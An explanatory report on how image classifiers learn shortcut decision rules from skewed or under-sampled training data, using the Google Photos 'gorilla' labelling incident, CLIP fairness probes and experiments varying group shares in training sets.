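# How image classifiers learn unintended decision rules from skewed training data and incomplete test coverage

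## How an image classifier is trained and tested

An image classifier is a computer model that takes an image and returns one or more labels from a set, such as "dog", "cat", "truck" and "plane". Engineers collect photographs that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its labels mostly agree with theirs, so nobody has to write out the steps for telling a cat from a dog. The model can reach this agreement in more than one way, and some are undesirable. A classifier with a good test score may identify cows by the grass under them. Another may label a dark-skinned person's face as an animal, as Google Photos did in 2015.

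### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a photograph as a block of numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), a set of Stanford lecture slides, uses the example of a colour picture of a cat, 800 by 600 pixels in size. Each pixel has three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue, so the picture contains 1.44 million numbers. If the camera moves, all the pixels change, but the picture still shows a cat. Programmers therefore have no obvious way to write a procedure for recognising cats by hand, whereas they can write one for sorting a list.

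Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass an image's pixel values through a series of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before. The second-to-last layer produces a much shorter list of numbers, called internal features. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) uses a ResNet-50, a standard fifty-layer network with 2,048 internal features. Roughly speaking, an internal feature is high when some visual pattern, such as a striped coat or a stretch of water, is present and low when it is absent. These patterns emerge from training, so engineers have to examine the features to find out what they represent.

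The last layer holds a weight for every pairing of an internal feature with a label. To score the label "cat", it multiplies each feature by its weight for "cat" and adds up the products. The label with the highest score wins. (A photo-tagging service that returns several labels can keep every label whose score passes a threshold.)

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. In an example from Li and colleagues, a photograph of a cat scores 3.2 for "cat" and 5.1 and −1.7 for the two wrong labels. The probabilities are 0.13 for "cat", 0.87 for the higher-scoring wrong label and almost 0 for the other, so the classifier mislabels the photograph.

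### Average-loss training

Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the model is on an image. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For the cat above, it is −log(0.13), or 2.04. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 1, the loss is 0. An untrained model with ten labels gives each one a probability of about 0.1, so its loss is about 2.3.

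Average-loss training chooses the model's parameters, meaning all its adjustable weights, so as to make the mean loss over the *n* training images as small as possible:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

*w* stands for the parameters, *x*ᵢ for the *i*-th image, *y*ᵢ for the label people gave it, *f* for the model's output and ℓ for the loss on that image. Training this way is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

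Nobody can solve for the best parameters of a large network directly, so training proceeds in small steps. The gradient of *L* lists, for every parameter, how fast the mean loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. One gradient step moves each parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

The number η sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of images instead of all *n*, and training takes many thousands of steps.

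The effect of a training step is easiest to see in the last layer. For a single image, the weight linking an internal feature to the correct label grows by η(1 − *p*)*h*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives the correct label and *h* is the value of the feature. In the cat example, 1 − *p* is 0.87. If one feature responds to the cat's ears and another to the sofa under it, and both have the same value, their weights for "cat" grow by the same amount. Photographs of dogs on sofas lower the sofa feature's weight for "cat", but only if the training set includes them.

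The formula also gives every photograph the same weight in the mean, 1/*n*. For example, if 10 of 10,000 training photographs showed people in dim light, those ten together would carry a thousandth of the weight. A kind of image like this, which is rare or absent in the training set relative to how often it comes up in use or how much it matters, is called an under-sampled region.

### Training, validation and test sets

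A low loss on the training images does not by itself show that a classifier will label new photographs correctly. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores all the training images and gives a new image the label of the stored one most like it. It makes no mistakes on the training set, however well or badly it labels new photographs, because every stored image is its own nearest neighbour.

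Engineers divide their labelled images into three sets, normally at random. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters, and the validation set to choose settings such as the step size, the number of layers and when to stop training. They use the test set to measure final performance, and the standard advice is to use it only once, at the end. The University of Cambridge course page *Dataset splitting* gives the example of someone with 100 test items whose method gets 64% right, while a rival method gets 68%. That person may be tempted to change a setting and test again. After enough rounds, some setting is likely to win by luck, and the score no longer measures how well the method works on new data.

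Because the split is random, the test set holds the same kinds of images as the training set, in about the same proportions. This makes it a same-distribution test set, which research papers call "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. It is the normal check because it exposes a model that has only memorised its training images, needs no extra data, and gives a single figure for comparing models. That figure is the aggregate accuracy, the share of all test images labelled correctly. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm now depends largely on whether it beats the best earlier result on a shared test.

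*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a good test score as a guarantee about aggregate performance on future data from the same source as the training data. The guarantee does not cover photographs from a different source, or any one kind of photograph from the same source.

### Decision rules, cues and shortcuts

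A classifier's decision rule is the mapping from image properties to labels that it actually applies, whether or not its makers intended it. A core feature is an image property that defines the class for the people who set the task, such as the shape of a bird. A cue is an image property that accompanies the class in the training data without defining it. In the research dataset Waterbirds, water behind the bird is a cue that was included on purpose. Many papers call a cue a "spurious feature".

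The internal features of real networks can respond to cues outside the main object. Singla and Feizi studied 232 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and selected the five internal features that contributed most to each class's score. They showed crowd workers the images that activated each feature most strongly and asked whether the feature marked the main object, a separate object or the background. The workers placed 160 of the 1,160 features outside the main object. For the class "band aid", for instance, one feature responded to fingers. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes and found 630 such features out of 5,000. In 15 classes, all five features were outside the main object. The network in the first study was specially trained to make its features easier for people to interpret, so the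 exact shares may not hold for an ordinary network.

A group is a subset of images that share stated properties, such as waterbirds on land or dark-skinned people in dim light. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue and works on images like those in the training set, but fails when the cue is missing or misleading. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world.

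Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. In every training image, a star stood at the top right or bottom left, and a moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on a same-distribution test set, in which the objects stood in the same places. On images in which position no longer predicted the label, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned to classify the objects by their position instead of their shape.

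At least three rules fit those training images: one based on shape, one based on position and one based on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three label the training and test images correctly, so nothing in the data favours shape. In The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the argument, three of the same researchers call position and shape equally valid solutions under the training setup, and see no reason to expect a network to learn one over the other. People choose shape because they already expect it to be the rule. The network's design also matters. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it could not have learned the position rule.

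Researchers have yet to agree on a formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out, and the stars and moons show why one is hard to find. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns predictions from data other than images, proposes that an input property is spurious if it carries information about the answer during training that the core feature lacks, and carries no such information in later use. This definition fits a medical case that D'Amour and colleagues discuss, in which surgeons draw ink around skin lesions that doctors have judged cancerous. The ink can reflect knowledge that is nowhere else in the photograph, so the most accurate rule for that dataset has to use it. But the definition leaves out the stars and moons, where the network relied on position even though shape determines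 the label with certainty and position adds no information. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures in which using the cue improves accuracy on the training data, as with the ink, from those in which the training data merely fail to rule the cue out, as with the stars and moons.

### What makes a rule unintended

A decision rule is unintended when it meets the training objective but defeats the designer's purpose. The network in the toy task achieved a low loss, as it was trained to do, but the loss formula includes only images and labels, not what the labels are for. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) notes that average-loss training measures loss only on data like the training data, so by definition it leaves performance on other data undetermined. The designer cannot simply add the purpose to the formula, because the intended rule for any complex task is mostly impossible to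 write down, which is why it is learned from examples. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule is intended lies "in the eye of the beholder", though in most tasks people would agree about it.

A classifier that errs at random makes mistakes on all kinds of images, whereas one that relies on a shortcut makes them mainly where the cue is absent or indicates the wrong class, and repeats them whenever such images appear. Errors can also come from wrong labels. If people have labeled wolves as huskies, a classifier that does the same is reproducing its training data, and the remedy is to correct the labels. In the toy task, by contrast, every star was correctly labeled "star".

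Adversarial examples are harder to distinguish from shortcuts. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for images altered on purpose to fool a model. They searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make a network return a wrong label of their choosing, and found changes that were hardly visible. A shortcut fails on unaltered images, such as an ordinary photograph of a cow on a beach. Yet the causes of the two can overlap. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced adversarial examples to patterns that predict the label well across a whole dataset but are brittle and mean nothing to a human viewer. A rule built on such patterns has much in common with a shortcut.

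That explanation covers only some adversarial images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, made adversarial images that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. After the small crops, flips, rotations and colour changes routinely used in training, about 86% of these images went back to their correct label, while adversarial images made by the usual method kept the wrong label about 95% of the time. The fragile images appear to exploit weaknesses specific to one network's weights rather than patterns in the data. Protecting classifiers against tampering is a separate research field, and the protection lowers accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that 30 ImageNet models hardened against tampering averaged 73.1% accuracy on normal images and 46.7% on altered ones, while the best ordinary model reached 91.0% on normal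 images.

This report covers errors on unaltered photographs with correct labels. The stars and moons example raises two questions about these errors. If several rules fit every training image, why does training produce the unintended one? And why does the test not reveal that this rule is wrong?

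## Cases in which people were labelled as animals

Google's Photos app, launched in May 2015, used an image classifier to group users' pictures by subject, so people could find their photographs of a lake or a dog without having written descriptions. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer, scrolled through the groups the app had made from his pictures. According to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), a radio report for which he gave an interview, the app had labelled his brother's graduation correctly but had filed a series of concert photographs of Alciné and a friend, both of whom are Black, under "gorillas".

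Racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries, so this label did far more harm than an ordinary mix-up. Alciné posted it on Twitter, and Google dealt with it within 14 hours. The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015) quotes a spokeswoman saying the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry". The article also reports that Flickr, a photo-sharing site, had been criticised that May for automatically tagging pictures of Black people with words including "ape" and "animal".

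### Two accounts of the cause

In The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), two former Google employees who had worked on the technology said the error occurred because the company had put too few photographs of Black people in the training set. They added that Google had failed to notice the problem before release because it had asked too few employees to try the feature. On this account, dark-skinned people were underrepresented in both the training data and the checks before release.

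Yonatan Zunger, then the technical lead for Google's social products, including Photos, gave a different explanation, telling Alciné on Twitter that such errors can come from obscured faces and from the "different contrast processing needed for different skin tones and lighting". In another tweet, which Colorlines reproduced, he wrote that the system had until recently confused white faces with dogs and seals. In a 2017 essay, *Asking the Right Questions About AI*, Zunger wrote that the training data included people of all races, unlike the data for Hewlett-Packard's face-tracking webcams, which had trouble with dark skin because they were trained only on white faces. Mind Matters' *Can an Algorithm Be Racist?* summarises the essay's main point, which is that mistaking a toddler for a seal is merely funny, whereas the history of comparing Black people to apes made the 2015 error serious,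 and nobody had built that history into the system.

The usual loss formula is consistent with Zunger's point, because it depends only on the probability of the correct label. Suppose a classifier gives "person" a probability of 0.2 for a photograph of a person. The loss is −log(0.2), or about 1.61, whether the rest of the probability goes to "seal" or to "gorilla". Unless engineers change the formula, training therefore does no more to prevent the insulting label "gorilla" than the comic label "seal".

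The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A training set can include people of all races and still contain few Black people, and Zunger gave no numbers. He also concedes in his essay that the usual standards for a good photograph favour white faces. A training set might therefore contain many pictures of Black people but few in which dim light or poor exposure hides their features. The under-sampled region would then be narrower than the former employees described. Alciné's concert photographs would fit this explanation, since concerts are usually dark. The correct graduation label adds little evidence, because a classifier could recognise a graduation from the caps and gowns without identifying anyone as a person.

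Whether the classifier did worse on Black people than on others remains disputed. Suppose it had labelled 3 in every 10,000 photographs of Black people as apes, and 3 in every 10,000 photographs of white people as dogs or seals (these numbers are also invented). Its error rate would then have been the same for both groups, and only the meaning of the wrong labels would have differed. If the figure for Black people had been 300 in every 10,000, a shortage of training photographs would be a much likelier cause. Google published neither its error rates nor the model, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. The planned fixes that Zunger listed in his tweets included "better recognition of dark-skinned faces", which suggests that the app recognised them less well than it should have. A firmer test would be a per-group learning curve, which plots a group's error rate against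 the number of its images in the training set.

For the same reason, "dark face means animal" is only a guess at the classifier's decision rule, based on the labels on a few photographs. Other rules would have produced the same labels, for example one that responds to low contrast within a face, or one that applies only when a face is both dark and partly hidden.

### The blocked label

Google's first remedy was to stop using the label "gorilla". Such a block changes the classifier's output but not its internal features or weights. A photograph that scores highest for "gorilla" gets its next-best label or none. Zunger also promised longer-term work on image recognition and on words to use carefully when labelling photographs of people.

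More than two years later, the block was still in place. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested Google Photos by loading 40,000 images into it and searching for animals. The app found pandas and poodles, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Searches for "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked well. WIRED also uploaded 20 photographs of chimpanzees and gorillas, and found some of them by searching for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo". A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked the four terms that returned nothing.

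By 2023 the block had grown to include baboons and orangutans. When The New York Times searched 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects, the only primates Google Photos found were lemurs. Apple's photo app behaved in the same way, and a search for "gorilla" returned only pictures containing the written word, such as one of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment. Amazon's app returned gorillas mixed with other primates, while Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals. A Google spokesman said that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". He also said that Google had improved its technology, partly by diversifying its image datasets, which is consistent with the former employees' account but does not confirm it.

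Google may have had a classifier by then that could tell people from apes. When the newspaper gave a picture of a gorilla to Google Lens, an image search tool, Lens returned pictures of other gorillas but did not name the animal. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could now make the distinction but were avoiding the risk to their reputations. The Lens result is weak evidence that Google could, since finding pictures that resemble a gorilla is easier than never mistaking a person for one.

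Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label. She argued that people rarely need to search for gorillas, while a single error would spread a harmful stereotype. With billions of users, she said, even a one-in-a-billion error will occur. But as long as the app never returns the label, nobody outside the company can check whether the underlying classifier has improved.

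In September 2024, Google introduced more descriptive queries in Google Photos and gave some users early access to Ask Photos, a conversational search that runs on its Gemini models (Aspinall, 2024, *Improved search in Google Photos*). Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that Ask Photos often struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The old block could be responsible, but so could the general unreliability that the same users describe.

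Google Photos still blocks some search terms. *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that a user got no results for "cannabis" or "marijuana", even in the older, classic search, while "hemp" brought up the expected pictures. *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search* (Mangalam, 2026) describes a button for switching between the two, so a new test for primates would have to cover both. Nobody seems to have published such a test for Google or Apple since 2023.

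### A security camera and an edited cartoon

Google encountered a similar error years later in its Nest home-security camera, according to a former employee who spoke to The New York Times. The camera's software, which distinguished familiar people from strangers on a property, mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests. Google corrected the error before customers had access to the product. The account comes from one unnamed source and includes no error rates. If it is accurate, the problem was not limited to the 2015 app, and testing before release could detect it.

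A report on Apple's software comes closer to identifying a decision rule. Roy A., a lawyer in Berlin, noticed that his iPhone 8 filed some pictures of Black people under "Tier", German for "animal". Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, investigated this for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated systems. His team took one of the pictures, which showed cartoon characters, and compared versions with darker and lighter skin. Apple's software labelled both versions "People" but added "Animal" to the darker one. Google Vision, an online labelling service, gave both versions similar labels, such as "Human Body", but added "Mammal" to the darker one. When the team tried other cartoon characters in Google Vision, a dark overlay on the skin was usually enough to produce an animal label.

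The edited cartoon is a counterfactual image, a copy in which one property changes and the rest stay the same. If the label changes too, that property probably caused the change. The cartoon is therefore better evidence about a rule than Alciné's album, where skin colour, lighting and pose all varied together. Darkening these drawings was enough to add the label. But a dark overlay also reduces the contrast within a face, a factor Zunger had mentioned, so the test cannot separate the effect of skin colour from that of contrast. Photographs might also give a different result.

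One of Kayser-Bril's colleagues, who is white, said that her phone had also labelled her children "Animal", so dark skin was not the only trigger for Apple's label. Kayser-Bril lists several possible causes of the racist results, including a training set with few Black people, labellers who used racist tags, and engineers who did not optimise their models for fairness. He concludes that nobody can identify the cause without an independent audit. Tracy Frey, a director for responsible AI at Google, told him that a model can learn or amplify biases already present in its data. This mechanism would differ from a scarcity of photographs, because a model could learn a biased association from many photographs.

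### The CLIP probe

In 2021 a team at OpenAI published error rates for separate groups of people, which Google and Apple had not done. The team was testing CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained on 400 million images paired with text. CLIP is a zero-shot classifier, meaning it sorts images into labels the user writes, without having been trained on those labels.

CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text, such as "a photo of a gorilla". Training brings the lists for matching images and texts closer together. To classify a new image, the program measures how similar its list is to the list for each label, then converts the similarities into probabilities. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, write this step as:

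$$p_j = \frac{e^{100\,c_j}}{\sum_k e^{100\,c_k}}$$

*c*ⱼ is the cosine similarity between the image and label *j*, a number between −1 and 1. The formula is the softmax function from the previous section, with every similarity first multiplied by 100, so small differences in similarity become large differences in probability. If a user supplies two labels with similarities of 0.25 and 0.24 (invented numbers), the first gets a probability of 73% and the second 27%. The probabilities must add up to 1 across the supplied labels, so even if none of them suits the image, the closest one still gets the highest probability.

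In *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues tested CLIP on 10,000 images from FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. They gave it 21 labels to choose from. Fourteen combined FairFace's seven race categories with the two genders. The team added the other seven ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") to test whether CLIP would apply demeaning labels to some groups more often than others.

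| FairFace category | Share given a non-human label | Share given a crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP chose a non-human label for 4.9% of all the images, but the rate for Black faces was nearly three times as high. The gap is too large to be due to chance, because the confidence interval for Black faces runs from 12.6% to 16.4% and the rate for every other group was below 8%.

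White faces had the third-highest rate of animal labels, above Latino and Middle Eastern faces, whereas they should have had one of the lowest if CLIP had simply treated a dark face as a sign of an animal. White faces also received crime-related labels most often, followed closely by Indian faces, so the most affected group differed between the two kinds of label. CLIP gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of the images of men and 9.8% of those of women.

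Age mattered as much as race. CLIP gave non-human labels to about 14% of people aged 20 or under, and crime-related labels to about 18%. The original list had labels for men and women but none for children, so Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child" and ran the test again. The share of people aged 10 to 19 given a non-human or crime-related label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. Among people in their thirties, it fell only from 13.9% to 13.4%.

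The model's weights and training data were the same in both runs, so the improvement came entirely from changing the list of labels. Many of the young people had received an insulting label because the list lacked a suitable one. The missing label does not explain the high rate for Black faces as easily, since the list had labels for Black men and women from the start. It could explain part of the gap if the Black people in the sample were younger than the others.

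Google's block also changes the label list, but it removes a label instead of adding one. Both changes can reduce offensive errors without changing what the model has learned. A user of CLIP can undo such a change by writing a different list. Agarwal and colleagues therefore warn that the results depend on which labels a developer includes and how they are worded, and describe their experiments as far from comprehensive.

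### Later models

Later tests of similar models found far fewer animal labels. *DataComp* (2023), which compares ways of selecting training data for models like CLIP, repeated the probe with its own models. The highest figure for non-human labels in any subgroup was 0.1%. The results are not fully comparable with CLIP's, because some of these models were trained on images with blurred faces.

Birhane and colleagues studied the effect of a larger training set by testing 14 models from OpenCLIP, an open collection of CLIP-style models. Some were trained on LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned images from the web, and others on LAION-2B, which has about two billion. The collection includes models of the same design trained on each set, so the effect of the data could be compared with the design held fixed.

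The team used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset as test images. The people pictured had stated their own race and gender, and they wore identical grey T-shirts and kept a neutral expression under standard lighting. The label list contained the seven offensive labels from the CLIP probe and a new label, "human being".

The animal labels scored close to zero in every model, with either training set. Birhane and colleagues describe a decrease as the data grew, but the largest change in any group was about two percentage points. The models chose "criminal" much more often, and the effect of extra data on that label depended on the size of the model. The table shows how often ViT-B-32 (151 million parameters) and ViT-L-14 (428 million) chose "criminal" for men.

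| Group | ViT-B-32, 400 million images | ViT-B-32, 2 billion images | ViT-L-14, 400 million images | ViT-L-14, 2 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99% | 80% | 12% | 77% |
| Latino men | 98% | 51% | 2% | 71% |
| White men | 89% | 33% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian men | 89% | 10% | 0% | 29% |

With more data, the smaller model applied the label less often and the larger one applied it much more often. Black men received the label most often in all four columns.

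In the larger model, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose by 65 percentage points between the two training sets, while the share labelled "suspicious person" fell by about as much and the share labelled "human being" hardly changed. The extra data had mostly replaced one insulting label with another. For white women, the share labelled "human being" fell by 56 points. An earlier comparison, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), found that moving from 400 million to 2.32 billion training images raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5% but halved the models' score for "human being" on the Chicago portraits, a decline that testing on ImageNet alone would have missed.

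Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a different list of labels, a synonym for "human being" or another model design could easily reverse the results. The portraits may also have raised the score for "criminal" in every group, because pictures of unsmiling people in identical T-shirts look somewhat like police photographs. That would not explain why the rates differ between groups, since everyone posed in the same way.

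The standard lighting also removes the poor light and half-hidden faces that Zunger blamed in 2015, so a score near zero for animal labels on these portraits doesn't show how the same models would label two friends at a concert. There seems to be no published count of animal labels for the leading models of 2025 and 2026.

Researchers can examine the data used to train the LAION models. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) provides labels for the people shown throughout that dataset, so others can compare a model's training data with its errors. Google's 2015 training set has never been open to this kind of study, so researchers have had to train their own classifiers, varying the number of images from each group, to test whether a shortage of images can cause such errors.

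## What a classifier does where it has few training images

The former Google employees blamed the 2015 error on a shortage of photographs of Black people. A shortage can have this effect because a classifier trained to minimize average loss learns only from its training images. When few of those images are of a particular kind, the labels the classifier gives them barely affect the average. Its labels for such photographs therefore depend mainly on what it has learned from other images. If the classifier computes internal features for a rare photograph that are much like those of a common class, it will usually give the photograph that class's label.

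According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), a network's output often drifts towards a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. That constant is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the image, which for a classifier is a set of probabilities that match how common each label was in training. The Google Photos error looks more like a case of resemblance to training images, since "gorilla" is unlikely to have been one of the most common labels in Google's training set.

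### Photographs that look alike to the model

An example with invented numbers shows how little a serious error can add to the loss. Suppose a training set of one million photographs includes 900 of gorillas and 100 of dark-skinned people that look alike to a half-trained model, meaning that they produce nearly the same internal features. The model has to give all 1,000 of them the same probabilities. If it gives "gorilla" a probability of *p* and "person" the rest, these photographs contribute the following amount to the mean loss:

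$$\frac{900\,(-\log p) + 100\,(-\log(1-p))}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

This amount is smallest when *p* is 0.9. The model then labels all 1,000 photographs "gorilla", which is right for 900 of them and wrong for the 100 that show people. Those 100 errors are 0.01% of the training set. The whole region adds about 0.0003 to the mean loss, so learning to separate the people from the gorillas perfectly would reduce the mean loss by at most that much.

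With further training, the classifier may still learn to separate people from gorillas. Each photograph of a person has a loss of −log(0.1), or about 2.3, and if some internal feature distinguishes the two, each training step will slightly raise that feature's weight for "person". The change is slow because the 100 photographs of people supply only one in 10,000 of the terms in the mean loss. A large network may also learn to label those 100 correctly from details peculiar to them, such as a particular shirt or stage, which will not help it label new photographs of people.

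Now suppose people run the classifier on their own albums, and 10,000 of their photographs fall in the same region, 9,990 of people and 10 of gorillas. The rule that was right for 90% of the region's photographs in training is now right for 0.1% of them. Researchers call this "label shift", a change in class frequencies between training and use while the appearance of each class stays the same. It is a likely problem for any classifier trained on a collection organised by class. ImageNet, for instance, has about as many training photographs of gorillas as of most of its other classes, although few family albums contain any.

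An engineer who knew both sets of frequencies could correct for label shift without retraining, by multiplying each class's probability by its new frequency divided by its training frequency, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the example, this would lower the probability of "gorilla" from 0.9 to 0.001. The classifier would label all 10,000 photographs "person" and make 10 errors, one for each gorilla, instead of 9,990. It would still be unable to tell a person from a gorilla in that region.

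### How error depends on the size of a group

More photographs of a group can reduce only part of a classifier's error on that group. To identify that part, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) imagined in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size, and taking the models' majority vote on each input. They compared that vote with the best possible rule, which gives each input its most probable label.

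A group's expected error then has three components. Noise, *N*, is the error that even the best possible rule makes, because the input does not contain enough information to settle the label. Bias, *B*, is the error that arises where the majority vote differs from the best possible rule. Variance, *V*, is the error that arises because individual models depart from the majority vote, depending on the sample each one got. (Where the majority is wrong, a departure from it can correct an error, so in a two-class problem it counts as negative.) The difference in error between two groups, 0 and 1, is:

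$$\left|\,(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\,\right|$$

More training examples reduce the variance component of error, a more flexible model can reduce bias, and only new kinds of measurement reduce noise. Chen and colleagues also proved that if two groups differ in noise, a model without extra information can have the same expected error on both only if it does worse than the best possible rule on at least one.

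The wrong label in the gorilla example could be due to noise, bias or variance. It would be noise if the photographs contained nothing that distinguished the people from the gorillas. It would be bias if a better model could distinguish them, but models of this kind nearly always returned "gorilla" when trained on similar samples. It would be variance if the label changed from one training sample to the next. More photographs of people might reduce the bias as well as the variance, because the label that most of these models return can change as the samples grow.

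Chen and colleagues tested their method on predictions of income, deaths in intensive care and book ratings, and assumed that a group's error falls towards a floor as its own examples increase. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, extended the formula and applied it to images. They added a term for the total number of examples, since images of one group can help a classifier with another:

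$$\text{loss of group } g \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n_g^{\,p}} + \frac{\tau^2}{n^{\,q}} + \delta$$

Here *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of training images from group *g*, and *n* is the number from all groups together. The other five values differ from group to group. The constants σ and τ set the size of the first two terms, and the exponents *p* and *q* set how fast they shrink. The last term, δ, is the loss that remains however many images engineers collect.

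In one experiment, Rolf and colleagues took photographs of birds, horses, cars and planes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. They trained a network to decide whether the thing in the picture moves by air or by land, and treated animals and vehicles as two groups. For animals, the best fit had σ = 1.9, *p* = 0.47, δ = 0.0011 and a τ of practically zero. The loss in this experiment is simply the error rate, so with 1,000 animal photographs the formula predicts:

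$$\frac{1.9^2}{1000^{\,0.47}} + 0.0011 \approx 0.142$$

That is an error rate of about 14%. The predicted rate is about 20% with 500 animal photographs and about 5% with 10,000. Halving the error takes roughly 4.4 times as many photographs. Because τ is practically zero, adding vehicle photographs makes no difference to the predicted error on animals.

Results for photographs of skin lesions were less encouraging. Rolf and colleagues measured performance on these by the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion higher than a randomly chosen benign one. For patients aged 55 or over, the exponent *p* was 0.20, so halving the loss takes about 32 times as many images of such patients. For younger patients, performance also depended on the total number of images, so images of older patients helped the classifier on younger ones.

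Rolf and colleagues warn that quite different values of these constants can fit the same results, and advise against reading the estimates literally. The general shape of the relationship is better supported. In the CIFAR experiment, with the size of the training set held fixed, the average loss over both groups rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the images.

The formula also implies that if two groups are equally hard to learn, the training set with the lowest *average* loss contains more of the smaller group than its share of the population. This is because the first few images of a group reduce its loss much more than later ones do. A small group's limited contribution to the average is therefore not a reason to leave it small in the training set. For example, if a group makes up 10% of users and the exponent *p* is 0.5 for both groups (invented numbers),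 the best share of the training set for that group is about 19%.

### Experiments that vary a group's share

The clearest evidence that scarcity itself causes errors comes from medical images, whose records often include the patient's sex and age. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays. They varied the share of women in the training set from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. They kept every training set at 48,568 images and gave the male and female sets the same number of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data and tested each model on men and women separately.

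Models trained only on men did worse on women, and models trained only on women did worse on men. Even when the smaller group made up 25% of the training set, the average AUC for that group was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Balancing the set did not significantly lower the AUC for the other sex. For example, a model trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on men as one trained on men alone, although its training set had half as many men. The same pattern appeared with two other network designs and with a second collection of X-rays, CheXpert.

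Because the amount of data and the number of sick patients stayed the same, the change in sex ratio must have caused the change in performance. But the ratio may not explain every gap between men and women. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment with only one X-ray per patient, since some patients in the first collection had as many as 184. They confirmed that the sex ratio in the training data affected performance, strongly for some diseases. But for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, their models did better on men in the first collection even when trained only on women. In CheXpert, the models did better on women.

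A difference in anatomy should produce the same gap in both collections. To test the suggestion that breast tissue obscures the lungs, Weng and colleagues cropped the lower two-fifths off each X-ray, but the gap remained. They also took pneumothorax models trained on each collection and tested them on the other. Whichever collection a model was trained on, a large gap appeared only when the *test* images came from the first collection. Something about those test images or their labels therefore contributes to the gap. Weng and colleagues found signs that many sick patients in the first collection were labelled "no finding", which would distort any measure of accuracy.

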